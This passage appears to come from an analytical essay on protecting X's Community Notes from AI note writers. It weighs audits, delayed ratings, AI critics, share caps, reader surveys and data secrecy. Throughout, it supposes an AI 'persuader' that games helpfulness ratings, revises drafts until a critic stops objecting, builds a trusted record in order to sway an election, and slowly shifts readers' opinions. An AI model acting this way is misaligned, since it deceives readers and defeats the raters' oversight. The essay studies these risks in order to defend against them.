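*Community by Design* (2025) suggests a way to reduce that drawback. Its proposed ranking would measure bridging separately within each community. A post could rank well by appealing across a community's internal divisions or by strongly representing one part of it, and the system would pair divisive posts with "balancing" content. For notes, this might mean showing two opposing notes together when neither wins general approval. Readers would at least learn that a dispute exists, but a false note could seem to deserve as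 much weight as the true one beside it.

### Accuracy audits and later judgments

Independent experts could check a random sample of Helpful notes and reduce the quotas of writers whose notes fail. Raters would still decide which notes appear. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the audit would add a third grade that polishing can't improve. In the earlier example, polishing earned 3 points with each camp and fact-checking earned 2. If fact-checking also earned 2 points on the audit and polishing earned none, the audit would have to count at least as much as one camp's approval to make fact-checking the better use of time.

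Experts would need to check a manageable number of notes, roughly 460, to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. X's Community Writer produced more than 3,600 Helpful notes in four weeks, so they would check about one in eight. If the audit is also meant to deter a persuader, the penalty for a false note has to be at least eight times the gain, because seven out of eight would go unchecked.

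Audits are the most direct defense against helpfulness hacking, but they bring back the experts whom many users distrust. A platform could recruit auditors from both parties and publish their reasoning, though the auditors might then deadlock on the same subjects as the raters. Auditing notes one at a time would also miss a slanted selection of true notes.

Raters could also check some notes by judging them again several weeks later, when more facts are available. A writer's record would then depend more on whether its notes proved true, as in Sobel's model. Measuring how often people change their minds would take 4,600 new ratings, ten for each of 460 notes.

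Delayed ratings would help most with breaking news, where an early claim may look plausible and later prove false. They would help less with claims that are never settled, and a persuader could learn to prefer those. They would also arrive too late to stop someone who had built up a good record in order to use it to influence one election. The published experiments on Community Notes don't test whether delayed ratings are more accurate than early ones.

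### AI critics for writers and raters

Li and colleagues propose having two AI systems debate a note to help raters evaluate it. One system would criticize the note, looking for misused sources, missing evidence and faulty logic, and the other would defend it. The rater would judge between specific arguments without researching the subject from scratch. This could expose subtle errors that raters tend to miss. It could also help with omissions if the critic were asked to list relevant facts that the note leaves out.

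The closest experiment is *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), in which 893 people wrote notes on political posts and revised them after feedback from GPT-4. The feedback argued against the note, supported it or restated it. Another 1,354 people, both Democrats and Republicans, rated how helpful the notes were before and after revision.

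In Mohammadi and Yasseri's experiment, notes improved most when writers received critical feedback and used it, but writers were less likely to use criticism than supportive feedback. Telling them that the feedback came from a human expert instead of an AI made no significant difference. The experiment measured use of the feedback by how closely the revised note resembled it. Writers chose how much to use, so more careful writers may account for part of the improvement. Because the experiment measured helpfulness, feedback that made notes more persuasive without making them more accurate would look just as successful.

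If everyone consults the same AI critic, one error can sway both camps at once, and the formula will count the result as agreement. A persuader could also keep revising its drafts until the critic found no more faults. Using several critics from different developers would reduce both problems, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

### Limits on one writer's share

Capping each operator's share of visible notes would reduce the influence of any slant the operator has, including slant in which posts it chooses to write notes on. In the earlier example, where one operator writes 55% of visible notes, a 10% cap would reduce the shift in the average slant from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.10.

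The cap would deprive readers of many notes. If X's accounts write 55 of every 100 visible notes, the platform would have to remove 50 of X's notes to bring its share down to a tenth, leaving 5 from X and 45 from everyone else. Other writers might fill some of the gap, but many posts with an AI note have no human-written alternative.

A cap also has to apply to operators, because one operator can easily create many accounts. Even if ten independent operators each had a tenth of the notes, the average would typically be about 0.32 from neutral, and farther if they all used the same underlying model.

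Li and colleagues suggest a milder measure that might achieve some of the same benefit. A platform could group nearly identical notes on a post and ask raters to judge a small, varied selection. This would stop one program from crowding out alternatives and save raters' time. It wouldn't help on posts where only one program had written notes.

### Measuring effects on readers

The remedies so far judge notes or the people who write them, and none directly tests for slow persuasion. A platform could do that by measuring how notes affect readers. It might randomly hide a small share of one writer's notes, then survey people who did and didn't see them. If readers of an AI company's notes gradually became less worried about AI, the survey could detect this even if every note was accurate and popular.

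Ovadya and Thorburn describe how to build such measurements into a feed. The platform occasionally asks users questions, such as how warmly they feel toward each party, and links their answers to posts they saw recently. A model trained on those answers predicts how users would respond to other posts, so they don't have to answer surveys constantly. But once the predictions affect ranking, they become another score to optimize, so the platform would need to keep collecting real answers.

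Small effects can only be detected with large samples. A simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 21,500 to detect the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. They needed fewer because they compared people's answers before and after the change and combined all five feeds. They also put one survey question a week into participants' feeds, but the answers showed no effects. A platform could therefore evaluate a writer's whole output over several months, but rarely a single note.

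A change in readers' opinions wouldn't by itself be evidence of manipulation, since a note that corrects an exaggerated fear should make people less afraid. Measuring knowledge as well as attitudes would help distinguish learning from persuasion. The comparison would also require withholding useful notes from some readers, which is hard to justify when a note warns about a scam or a medical danger.

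### Secrecy and openness

X publishes its scoring code and ratings, which lets a persuader build a simulated jury of raters. Hiding them would make this harder, but Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy is generally not considered a robust solution, because people can work out much of a rule by watching its decisions, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage over everyone else. That advantage is unfair, and under Frankel and Kartik's model it also makes the score less informative. If only a few writers know how to game the score, writers differ more in their ability to game it, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality.

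Other models differ on how much transparency is best. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that greater transparency could raise the average quality of content under engagement ranking, because tricks then take less effort. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models someone trying to learn another person's type from a performance measure that the person can secretly manipulate. In that model, too much transparency can inhibit learning, and the measure becomes uninformative as both sides become extremely patient. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully understand the rule, which is probably closer to the position of most human note writers.

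Secrecy would make Community Notes harder for outsiders to scrutinize. They used the public data to discover how much influence the most active raters have, how often election notes fail and how concentrated AI writing has become. Without the data, users would have to rely on X's account of a system in which X is also the largest writer.

Delaying some of the data could preserve most of this scrutiny. X now gives successful AI writers real-time ratings. It could withhold these until a note's status settled, then publish everything. Persuaders could still train on old ratings, but they would have to submit each note without knowing how current raters were responding. Honest writers would lose a quick way to withdraw bad notes, and auditors would get the same records later.
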